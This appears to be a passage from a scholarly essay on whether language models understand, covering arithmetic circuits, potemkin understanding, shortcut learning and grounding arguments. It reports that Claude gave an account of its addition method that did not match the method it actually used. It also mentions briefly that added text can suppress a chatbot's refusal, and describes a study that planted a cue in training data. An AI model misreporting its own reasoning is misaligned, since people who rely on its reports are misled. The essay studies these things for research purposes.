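The main example is 226 − 68 = 158. In Llama3-8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a pattern in just one of the operands, for example when the first is even. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another does the same for numbers that end in 8. Both rules apply to 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 would also fit a third rule for numbers from 140 to 160. No single rule gives the answer, and each neuron adds only a little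 to the answer's score.

Nikankin and colleagues selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each operation and matched 91 per cent of them to a simple rule. To check that the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and usually fell less on other sums. The other rules presumably made up for some of the loss.

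On average, more of the model's rule neurons matched the sums it got wrong than the sums it got right, but they promoted the correct answer less strongly on the sums it got wrong. Some rules also had gaps, and a neuron might respond to most of the cases it should but not all.

Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of grokking either. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training, the rules developed gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic accuracy at the earliest stage they examined. They conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They admit that people chose the types of rule to look for. They also studied only models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder for the models to work digit by digit.

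### Circles in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, along with Llama3.1-8B. They reached a rather different conclusion. The models represent a number *a* roughly as a point on a helix, with one coordinate for its size and two for its position on each of several circles:

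*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

*T* is the number of steps in a full turn. For example, the circle with ten steps records the last digit, and the one with two steps records whether the number is even. There are nine coordinates in all. The researchers replaced GPT-J's real state with one built from only these coordinates. At the best layer for each, the built state had about 86 per cent as strong an effect on the answer to a sum as the real one.

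Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by turning these circles, as Nanda and colleagues' network does. In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that this procedure may be only one of several the model uses. Other researchers had already found one-layer networks that do modular addition in a different way.

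The two accounts are closer than they sound. Taken alone, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb about last digits. But if other neurons respond most strongly to other last digits, the group as a whole marks a position on the ten-step circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Some of their evidence is less easily explained by circles, such as neurons that respond to a single range of results.

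### Eight months after June

Language models also represent the months on a circle of 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month eight months after June by doing an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. One would expect it to move eight places round the circle instead, much as the small network would.

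Queloz and Beckmann use this question as their example. By layer 18, attention has brought the month and the number of months together at the last token. There, 28 feed-forward neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, do most of the adding. They fall into groups that work on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, none of which is related to the calendar. On the five-step circle, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19. The 20-step circle separates these numbers, but it places 13 and 15 only 18 degrees from 14. The two-step circle places 13 and 15 on the opposite side from 14. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to the neighbouring months.

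Later layers convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how this conversion works, but they showed that the model's internal state contains the sum. They took the state for "six months after August", where the sum is 8 + 6 = 14, and inserted the relevant part into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across many such questions, it gave the expected number, with or without the extra hundred, over 60 per cent of the time, and it never answered with a month. Inserting the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

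The same neurons also add days to weekdays and hours to times. Switching off all 28 cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer cut it only to 86. The other layers were still working, and Nikankin and colleagues counted neurons in 16 layers, so these 28 are only part of the model's arithmetic. But the results show that the model has one adding mechanism with several uses, as one would expect if it had learned something general about addition.

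Even so, the model is not very reliable with months. It got 82 per cent of the questions right when the number of months was at most 12, and most of its mistakes came when the answer went past December. When it got a question wrong, Feucht and colleagues could often recover the right sum from its internal state, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month, so a general procedure for one step doesn't guarantee the right answer if the next step is weak. They studied only one model and didn't ask it to count backwards.

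### 36 + 59 in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Queloz and Beckmann describe two paths in the model. One estimates the size of the answer from stored sums and gets a value near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It includes a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and favours answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

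This combination works better than either part alone. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the model chooses the one closest to the first path's estimate, it will be right whenever that estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 is close enough to 95, but an estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

When someone asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method works, but Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude had used a different one. This is probably because people often write out the carrying method, so a model can learn to describe it from text, whereas it has to find its own way of predicting the answer to a sum. When it introduced the research, Anthropic pointed out that people don't know every detail of how their own brains work either.

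Claude's account was fine as a justification of 95, and a teacher who wanted to know why the answer is 95 would have accepted it, but it was false as a report of what the model had just done. This matters for definitions that rely on explanations. At Level 2 of Reid and Vempala's scale, a system has to show its steps, and Claude could pass by showing the steps of a method it had not used.

### Whether a set of heuristics can be a procedure

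Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a real algorithm and suggest that improving models' mathematics may take fundamental changes to how developers build and train them. Queloz and Beckmann think this kind of contrast is often a mistake. They call it the "heuristic exclusion fallacy" to infer that a model's answer can't have come from a sound process because the model relied on a rule that would be unsound by itself. When Claude adds, the rough estimate is part of the sound process.

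They seem right that the inference is invalid. Each circle in Nanda and colleagues' network is ambiguous too, and nobody calls that network a bag of heuristics. But it doesn't follow that every collection of rules is a procedure. The entries in a table of memorised sums also give the right answers together, and calling the table a procedure would make the word useless here.

A better test is whether the way the parts fit together makes the result correct. The circles in the small network all apply the same formula and cover every number, so one can prove that the right answer gets the highest total score. There is also an argument for 36 + 59, provided the estimate is close enough. There is no such argument for the rules in Llama3-8B. Each rule was useful in training over some range, but nothing ensures that the others cover its gaps, and the only way to find out whether they do is to try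 the sums.

Claude's method also gets harder as the numbers get longer. To add two six-digit numbers this way, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of the sum, which means getting nearly every digit right. Carrying uses the same small step for each column, however many columns there are. A model could break a long sum into short ones by writing out its work, but then the written steps would supply the general procedure.

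### Whether understanding needs a general procedure

If a model gets all 10,000 sums right using a few thousand overlapping rules, Leyton-Brown and Shoham would say it understands addition within that range, because they judge only its answers. Freeborn would ask how far the rules compress the sums. Beckmann and Queloz would not place the model in their highest tier of understanding until it had a compact circuit, although their later account also credits a sound coalition of rules.

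One argument for requiring a general procedure is that addition is a single operation. Someone who can add 36 and 59 but has no idea how to add 136 and 59 seems to have missed what the two sums have in common. The Llama model's adding mechanism is good evidence on this point because it uses what sums, months and hours have in common.

But a general procedure isn't enough for understanding. A pocket calculator has one, and few people would say that it understands addition. A pupil who carries digits correctly without knowing why has one too. Another pupil might use rules of thumb to see that 36 + 59 must be a bit less than 100 and end in 5, and many teachers would say that she has the better feel for numbers. If that is right, having a compact procedure differs from understanding addition, and it is a mistake to rank models only by whether they have such a procedure.

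The procedure still has the advantage over the rules that someone can check it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out how it did so. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that on a mixture of subtraction and addition. The new model used the copied circuits for both. Anyone who knows how such a circuit works can predict which sums it will get right, including ones nobody has tried. With a bag of heuristics, even a perfect score on the first 10,000 sums is little evidence that the model will get 136 + 59 right.

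## What a right or wrong answer shows about the process behind it

GPT-4o could explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a four-line poem rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when researchers gave it a poem missing the last word of its third line, it chose "soft", although the first line ended in "out". They then asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", and it correctly said no.

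*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can fail to understand a concept even when it passes the tests by which people show they understand it. The paper names this sort of failure after the sham villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why a short exam works for people

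An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about its subject. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, it can still test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

Their formal version starts with an interpretation *f* of a concept, which gives a text 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest possible set of texts *S* such that, for any interpretation *f* that a person might have,

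if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *c* on the whole keystone but not everywhere else.

Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways, by thinking the lines have five, eight and five syllables or by thinking any three-line poem counts. A single question could then be the keystone, such as whether a five-eight-five poem about a frog is a haiku. People with either mistaken belief would say yes, so anyone who says no must understand what a haiku is. But a model might apply the correct rule to poems about animals and accept any three lines about anything else. It would still answer correctly, because the question only rules out the two human mistakes.

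This definition is strict, since misjudging a single text makes *f* differ from *c*. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would allow a system some mistakes, so it matters how often models that pass the keystone make mistakes afterwards.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used definitions as the keystone, and the models got 94.2 per cent of them right. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write examples that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

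The models failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a rate of 0.55, which is double the actual error rate so that 1 represents random guessing. The models were therefore wrong about 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results on the writing tasks differed widely between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23 per cent and Qwen2-VL failing 62 per cent.

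Asking only for a definition is a weak test of understanding, so the researchers also tried keystones that required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never measured how often people fail the same tasks. Its author still expects that people would do better. This comparison matters because the framework depends on which mistakes people make. The researchers do give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these don't show how often people fail the tasks. Some questions were also matters of judgement. For the psychology concepts, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask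 whether they are overreacting, and a model that disagrees with one of these labels hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

A second test used no outside labels. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so only 1.5 per cent of the time. But about a third of o3-mini's marks were wrong in a third test, in which models wrote questions, answered them (sometimes deliberately wrongly) and marked the answers.

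GPT-4o's contradictions are also a problem for the formal definition. If it accepts "soft" when writing but rejects it when checking, no single *f* describes its interpretation of ABAB.

All these models are now old, but newer ones can also state a rule and then fail to use it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with altered physical laws. None of the 15 attempts passed overall, though some passed individual checks. Typically, a model correctly named the new law of decay and then calculated its answer with a formula from ordinary physics. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) describes a model that correctly defined a neutralization reaction but applied the term to a reaction that didn't fit the definition.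 These tests differ too much from the 2025 one to show whether the gap between stating a rule and using it has narrowed.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

In these cases a mistake exposed the problem, but a model can also answer correctly by using a cue that merely happens to accompany the right answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted such a cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and put the names of two actors into about 0.3 per cent of the 24,862 training reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They tested the model on new reviews with different names inserted. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

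| Actor's name in the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | 84 | 70 | 77 |
| Name that matches the verdict | 97 | 87 | 92 |
| Name that contradicts the verdict | 54 | 33 | 44 |

A tester whose reviews contained the same coincidence would have measured 92 per cent and overrated the model. When the researchers added the names to 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a contradictory name.

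Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the name affects the answer through an early feed-forward layer, which adds information about the actor, and a few late attention heads, which use this information to push the model towards a verdict. To test this route, they gave the model positive reviews with a neutral name but inserted the activity that the "negative" name produces along the route. Accuracy fell by 11 points, compared with 19.5 when the review contained the "negative" name itself, so the route explains more than half of the effect.

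Queloz and Beckmann rightly use this study to show that good performance may rest on shortcuts. But the model also scored 77 per cent on reviews that kept their original names, so it had learned something about reviews besides the planted name, though the planted name often outweighed it.

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned, without planting a cue, to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Its training data contained over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a later critique, reports that Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

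In one of the experiments, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree or J to reject it. Centaur normally receives the instructions and a record of what the person saw, chose and won. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed this input in three ways for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always output J, or removed everything except the person's choices.

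Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models did on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or false ones. It did better on two of the tasks when given only the choices.

The first two results are weaker than they look. The record still lists the points a person won or missed, so the task isn't hard to guess. Centaur is also meant to predict what a person will do, so if the record shows the person pressing other keys, a good predictor should probably disregard the instruction to output J. The third result is stronger evidence, because a bare list of choices contains only patterns such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, similarly attribute much of Centaur's advantage to the way people's choices depend on their earlier ones. Such patterns are real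 facts about people, but a model can use them to predict choices well without using any information about what those people were trying to do.

Centaur did best with its original input, so it makes some use of the rest. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* adds that Centaur predicted choices in situations missing from its training data, an ability Liu and Ding didn't examine. Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the wider research programme "is not refuted" but that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof. That seems about right, given that they tested four tasks.

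### Wrong answers with a sound procedure inside

A model that gets something wrong may still contain a procedure that would have got it right. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish five possibilities, each of which could explain why GPT-4o wrote "soft":

- The model has no procedure for finding a rhyme.
- It has one, but a request to fill a gap doesn't activate it.
- The procedure is active but works on the wrong material. The second line of the poem ended in "frost", which sounds a good deal more like "soft" than "out" does, so the model may have matched the wrong line.
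- The procedure favours a word that rhymes with "out", but other mechanisms favour a word that suits a sitting cat, and they win.
- The procedure needs more steps than the model can complete before it has to produce the word.

We can't tell from the three answers about the poem which of these happened. For this reason Queloz and Beckmann think "potemkin" is the wrong word. A Potemkin village has nothing behind the front, whereas GPT-4o could state the rule and notice when a word broke it.

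Other models provide examples of the less obvious cases. Adding certain text to a dangerous request can stop a chatbot from activating the mechanism that normally makes it refuse. The taxi model that got lost on long trips had a good map but sometimes misplaced the taxi on it.

Queloz and Beckmann cite research by Kim, Valentino and Freitas on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, as an example of a procedure that others override. This syllogism is valid if there are apples: all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. A language model is less likely to accept it than a valid argument that all apples are fruits because they are edible fruits. The two examples don't match exactly, since only the second has a conclusion about all apples. But the researchers also looked inside the model and found a circuit that correctly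 assesses an argument's form, and other mechanisms that respond to its content and override the circuit. In a study of balancing parentheses, strengthening the reliable mechanisms could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. This is even more direct evidence, because such a gain would be very hard to achieve if the model had no sound procedure.

A model that reasons in writing can take more steps, since it can read what it has written and continue from there. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models on what characters believe, using stories altered to mislead. A version of Claude that reasons in writing did significantly better than one that doesn't. The paper suggests that the extra steps and the extra training in reasoning both helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps.

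More reasoning steps don't help if a model keeps its wrong belief. *TuringSpace* (2026) followed the written reasoning of open models as they tried to solve interactive puzzles from screenshots. Models that formed a wrong belief questioned it at least once in 89.4 per cent of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5 per cent. In 36 attempts a model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it, usually after describing something on the screen that wasn't there, so a lack of room to reason can't explain those failures.

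Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) warn against "anthropocentric bias", which Queloz and Beckmann describe as applying a conception of understanding that fits human minds to models. When a person can't complete a simple rhyme, we reasonably doubt that she knows what a rhyme is, because the abilities to explain, check and produce rhymes usually go together in people. In a model, each ability may depend on a separate mechanism.

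Mancoridis and colleagues start from the same premise as Millière and Rathkopf, that models needn't make mistakes in human patterns. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that passing a human exam shows less about a model than about a person, and Millière and Rathkopf conclude the same about failing one. If the premise is true, both conclusions follow. But the second could excuse any failure, since one can always suppose that the model had a sound procedure and something overrode it. That supposition needs evidence of the kind the parentheses study supplied.

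### Many circuits for one task

If researchers find a sound circuit that stays idle during some of the model's correct answers, they might conclude that those answers come from a cruder process. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the "localisation fallacy" because it assumes that a model has only one sound way to do the task.

In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If researchers suppress one of these heads, others in later layers make up for it.

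*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this further. As Queloz and Beckmann report, the researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could maintain its performance on a task with all the others masked. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, they found multiple circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed at first to form a common core, but the researchers could still find a working circuit when they excluded any one of them.

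This shows that other circuits may be able to do the same task as the first one researchers find, but not that GPT-2 normally uses all of them. A network has an enormous number of subsets of connections, and a search for subsets that succeed at the task may find some that can do it alone but contribute little when the whole network is running. To show which circuit produced a particular answer, researchers would have to intervene on that circuit in the complete model, and even then a backup circuit might hide the effect.

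### Understanding as sound circuitry in control

In September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann proposed a definition of understanding based on "sound" circuitry. A set of features, connections and circuits is sound to the extent that its states correspond, roughly and not by accident, to the things and dependencies that matter to the task, and that it would produce correct answers if it controlled the output. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if sound circuitry for the task is present, the case activates it, it works from a correct reading of the case, and it controls the answer. The circuitry can combine parts that would each fail alone, like the two paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59, and it needn't be the same every time.

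Anyone who says that a model understands something must specify the task, the range of cases and the conditions, such as whether the model may reason in writing. GPT-4o might therefore understand the ABAB rhyme scheme when it explains the scheme or checks a rhyme, but not when it completes a poem. Such a narrow claim is useful to someone who only wants rhymes checked. But it gives up part of the ordinary idea of understanding, which Hills kept by listing explaining a reason together with applying it to similar cases.

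The definition separates the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold*. Depth depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold on how reliably the model applies it correctly and lets it determine the answer. Take two imaginary models that each get 60 out of 100 sums right. The first has a method that works for only 60 of the sums and uses it every time. The second has a method that works for all 100, but the method controls the answer only 60 per cent of the time. If neither is ever right by luck, the scores are

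first model: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

second model: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

The first model has a firm hold on a shallow understanding and needs to learn a better method. The second has a deep understanding but a weak hold on it, and may only need help using what it has. Queloz and Beckmann mention an experiment that fits the second case. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) took a model that had not been trained to reason and nudged its internal states so that it planned, checked or backtracked at suitable moments. This closed most of the gap between that model and a fully trained reasoning model.

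Rewording a test can sometimes separate depth from hold, so Queloz and Beckmann's claim that only inspecting the model's insides can do so is a little too strong. If a tester asked for the same 100 sums in different words, the first model should fail on the same 40, while the second would probably fail on different ones. But if the second model's method never activated for sums above a certain size, its failures would repeat too, and the tester would have to look inside the model.

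### Judging and checking soundness

People can use mathematics to check whether a circuit for addition is sound, and doctors know which symptoms go with preeclampsia. In general, people can tell whether a model's features match a subject only if they understand the subject and interpret the features correctly. This is a problem for the doctor with an unusual case, whom the definition should help. Queloz and Beckmann argue that she can't rely on the model's record in similar cases, because she would have to know the disease to tell which cases are similar. But she would also have to know the disease to tell whether the model's circuitry matches it.

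They could answer that a general circuit's record on familiar cases is evidence for its answers on new ones. If the circuit that produced the new diagnosis has also handled well-understood diseases correctly, the doctor has some reason to trust the result. How strong that reason is depends on whether the new disease resembles the old ones in the ways that matter to the circuit, so this answer reduces the problem of similarity but doesn't solve it.

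Checking is harder still in the largest models, which nobody can fully reverse-engineer. Queloz and Beckmann accept this but think that evidence about one type of task is often enough. They note that system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, increasingly include evidence from inside the model. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts. Having many circuits also makes checking harder, because anyone vouching for a model's grasp has to know that whichever circuit handles the next case is sound too.

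When such evidence is missing, Queloz and Beckmann recommend testing a model on new cases and changing both details that shouldn't matter and details that should. Swapping the actors' names was a test of this kind. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could use the same tests, so the two definitions currently lead to similar work on the largest models.

The definitions still differ. A model that gave every right answer from unsound circuitry would meet Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition but not Queloz and Beckmann's, which is therefore mechanism-based. It is still functional in a looser sense, because it describes internal states by what they correspond to and what they do, without requiring any particular material or any experience.

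Someone who holds that performance alone is enough for understanding might reply that sound circuitry is valuable only because it predicts right answers in new cases, so it is evidence of understanding rather than part of it. Suppose every review the film classifier ever received contained a name that indicated the verdict, and the classifier sorted them all correctly by name. On the performance view, it would have understood how to sort those reviews. Queloz and Beckmann would disagree, because the name has nothing to do with what the reviewer thought of the film. Both sides would expect the classifier to fail if the names changed, so they would give its users the same warning.

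## The objection that text alone cannot supply meaning

A model could have sound circuitry for everything people write about coconuts, and a critic could still deny that it knows what "coconut" means. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny this of any system that has learned only from text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

They use the word *form* for whatever one can observe of language, such as ink marks, sounds or the movements of a signer's hands. Meaning relates form to something outside language:

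*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*E* is the set of expressions, and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning what people use expressions to get across. *M* contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* can convey *i*. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*, and knowing what the words conventionally mean is only part of this. "Napoleon" conventionally names an emperor, but when a photographer asks a woman to "do a Napoleon", she works out that she should put a hand inside her coat.

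With these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Meaning relates expressions to things outside language.
2. A language model learns only from expressions.
3. Expressions by themselves don't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it reads.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Sutskever in effect rejects it, since he thinks that text contains enough information to recover much of the process that produced it. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a reflection of meaning, for example that "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar contexts. But they don't think a learner can work out from such patterns what "coconut" refers to, and they defend this with a story.

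### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

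As long as A only wants to chat about her day, O does well. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A talked about ropes and nails. A accepts this, but only because she assumes that a person is writing and supplies the meaning herself. Finally, when an angry bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, O has nothing useful to tell her.

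Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do much better, usually telling the person not to run, to back away while facing the bear and to look as large as possible. They can also suggest what to do with the sticks.

These models have read a great deal about bears, whereas O had only two people's small talk. A defender of the argument can point to this difference, but it suggests that O failed because he had too little text of the right kind. Bender and Koller say that the amount makes no difference, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner can avoid memorising them by finding a general procedure, as the small network did when it learned to add pairs of numbers it had never seen.

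Their second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program running. They think it would be absurd to ask this model what a program outputs, because its training data lack what it needs to answer. They acknowledge that such code contains tests, which might state that add(2, 3) should equal 5, but reply that the learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. It's hard to see why this would be necessary, since the 5 is a token the model has to predict, and working out what "add" does is a good way to predict it.

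The argument also implies that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of its behaviour. Today's chatbots can't strictly refute this, because developers also train them on people's ratings and often on images. But Bender and Koller's treatment of translation raises doubt about whether any success could. They consider programs that learn to translate using separate texts in two languages, and admit that high accuracy would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest that accurate translation may not, in that case, require understanding. One could say the same about advice on bears. The argument would then rest entirely on the definition of meaning, and no test of behaviour could count against it.

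Bender kept to her position in a September 2026 interview with *Undark*, saying that people differ from machines in attaching meaning to words. The 2020 paper offers the explanation that Downes found missing from the interview, which is that people connect words with what they and others intend. The paper doesn't explain how a human brain makes that connection.

### The dictionary and the ant

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to the people reading its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters and their definitions. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, but someone with no first language couldn't begin.

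Harnad's proposed solution was to connect some basic symbols to an ability to pick things out with the senses. Other words could then get their meaning from descriptions, without each needing its own connection to the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise the first zebra she meets.

A language model calculates with long lists of numbers instead of symbols, but Mollo and Millière point out that this doesn't solve the problem, because one can also ask what the numbers are about. They call this version the vector grounding problem.

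Putnam imagined an ant whose line in the sand happens to look like Churchill. He argued that the likeness doesn't make the line refer to Churchill, and that tracing the letters of Churchill's name wouldn't either. He then applied the example to a machine that talks convincingly about apples but couldn't recognise one. Two such machines could go on talking to each other about apples even if the rest of the world had disappeared. Putnam concluded that the machine's words no more refer to apples than the ant's line refers to Churchill.

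### Whether understanding needs a body

Some critics think that the missing connection requires a body and a life in the world. Cheryl Chen's example of rain and Weinberger's example of hunger illustrate this objection. Bender and Koller add evidence about how children learn to talk. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants learning English could learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds by spending time with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned an object's name from someone attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

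This is good evidence about children, who hear far less language than a model reads, but weaker evidence about what a different kind of learner can do. It also supports a slightly different claim from Bender and Koller's, because television has pictures as well as words, and what those children lacked was another person to interact with. If the finding applied directly to machines, it would also count against training on captioned photographs, which Bender and Koller consider promising.

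People who have been blind from birth can explain that ripe strawberries are red and that orange is closer to red than to blue, though they know this only from what others have told them. So a person can learn a good deal about color words without sight, the sense that seems to ground them. Critics can answer that blind people touch strawberries, eat them and live among the people who describe them. Nobody has learned a language without any senses, so the example doesn't show that text alone could supply meaning.

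The demand that a system have a life with needs is different, because adding a camera or a robotic arm wouldn't meet it. This demand seems most plausible for words like "hunger". It's harder to see why a system would have to get hungry to understand that Austin is the capital of Texas.

### Where the connection could come from

One reply uses an idea from Putnam himself. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because his word was connected through other speakers to people who could tell the two apart. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this idea to models. Unlike the ant's line, a model's use of "Churchill" has a history that involves Churchill, since it goes back through the training text to writers who had met him or had read others who did. Mandelkern and Linzen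 argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even though the model has only received text.

This seems a good answer to the ant. But the philosopher Saul Kripke, who helped develop this theory of names, thought that a speaker must also intend to use a name for whoever it already named. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a model has or needs such an intention. Reference is also not enough for understanding, since the words in a printed encyclopedia refer to things but the encyclopedia understands nothing. Similarly, O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts because of A and B, but he still couldn't pick one out.

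Mollo and Millière look inside the model for the connection to the world, in the functions that training gives the model's states. They argue that when people rate a chatbot's answers partly by whether they are true, training favours states that lead to true answers, so those states get the function of being right about the world. This is their reply to sceptics who object that training selects the states only for predicting text. They make a weaker claim about pre-training, which they think can have the same effect in limited domains, where a model predicts text by tracking what the text describes.

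The weak point is that raters reward what they believe and like. If they all share a mistake about a bridge, training reinforces the mistake. Automatic checks avoid this problem in subjects such as mathematics and programming, but they don't exist for most of what people talk about.

Another reply draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. In one of his examples, a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. If the assistant reliably brings the right thing, it would be odd to insist that he might not know what the word means. A program that orders a slab when a builder asks for one seems to use the word in much the same way.

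Bender and Koller reply that Wittgenstein's slogan is about using words to convey intents to real people, not about where the words occur in a collection of texts. They are right about pre-training, when the model talks to nobody, but people ask a deployed chatbot for things and act on its answers. Using words with other people also involves commitments, however. Someone who promises to bring a slab on Tuesday owes an explanation if she doesn't, and it is doubtful that a chatbot can owe anyone anything. On this view, a chatbot would take part in some uses of language, such as answering requests, but not in others, such as promising.

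### Training on images and on the results of actions

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on many sentences and photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It can't answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing in its training links the word "dog" to any part of a photograph. Developers now train many models on images paired with text, and these models can often answer such questions. This is consistent with the argument, which covers only systems trained to predict strings. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from paired data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend.

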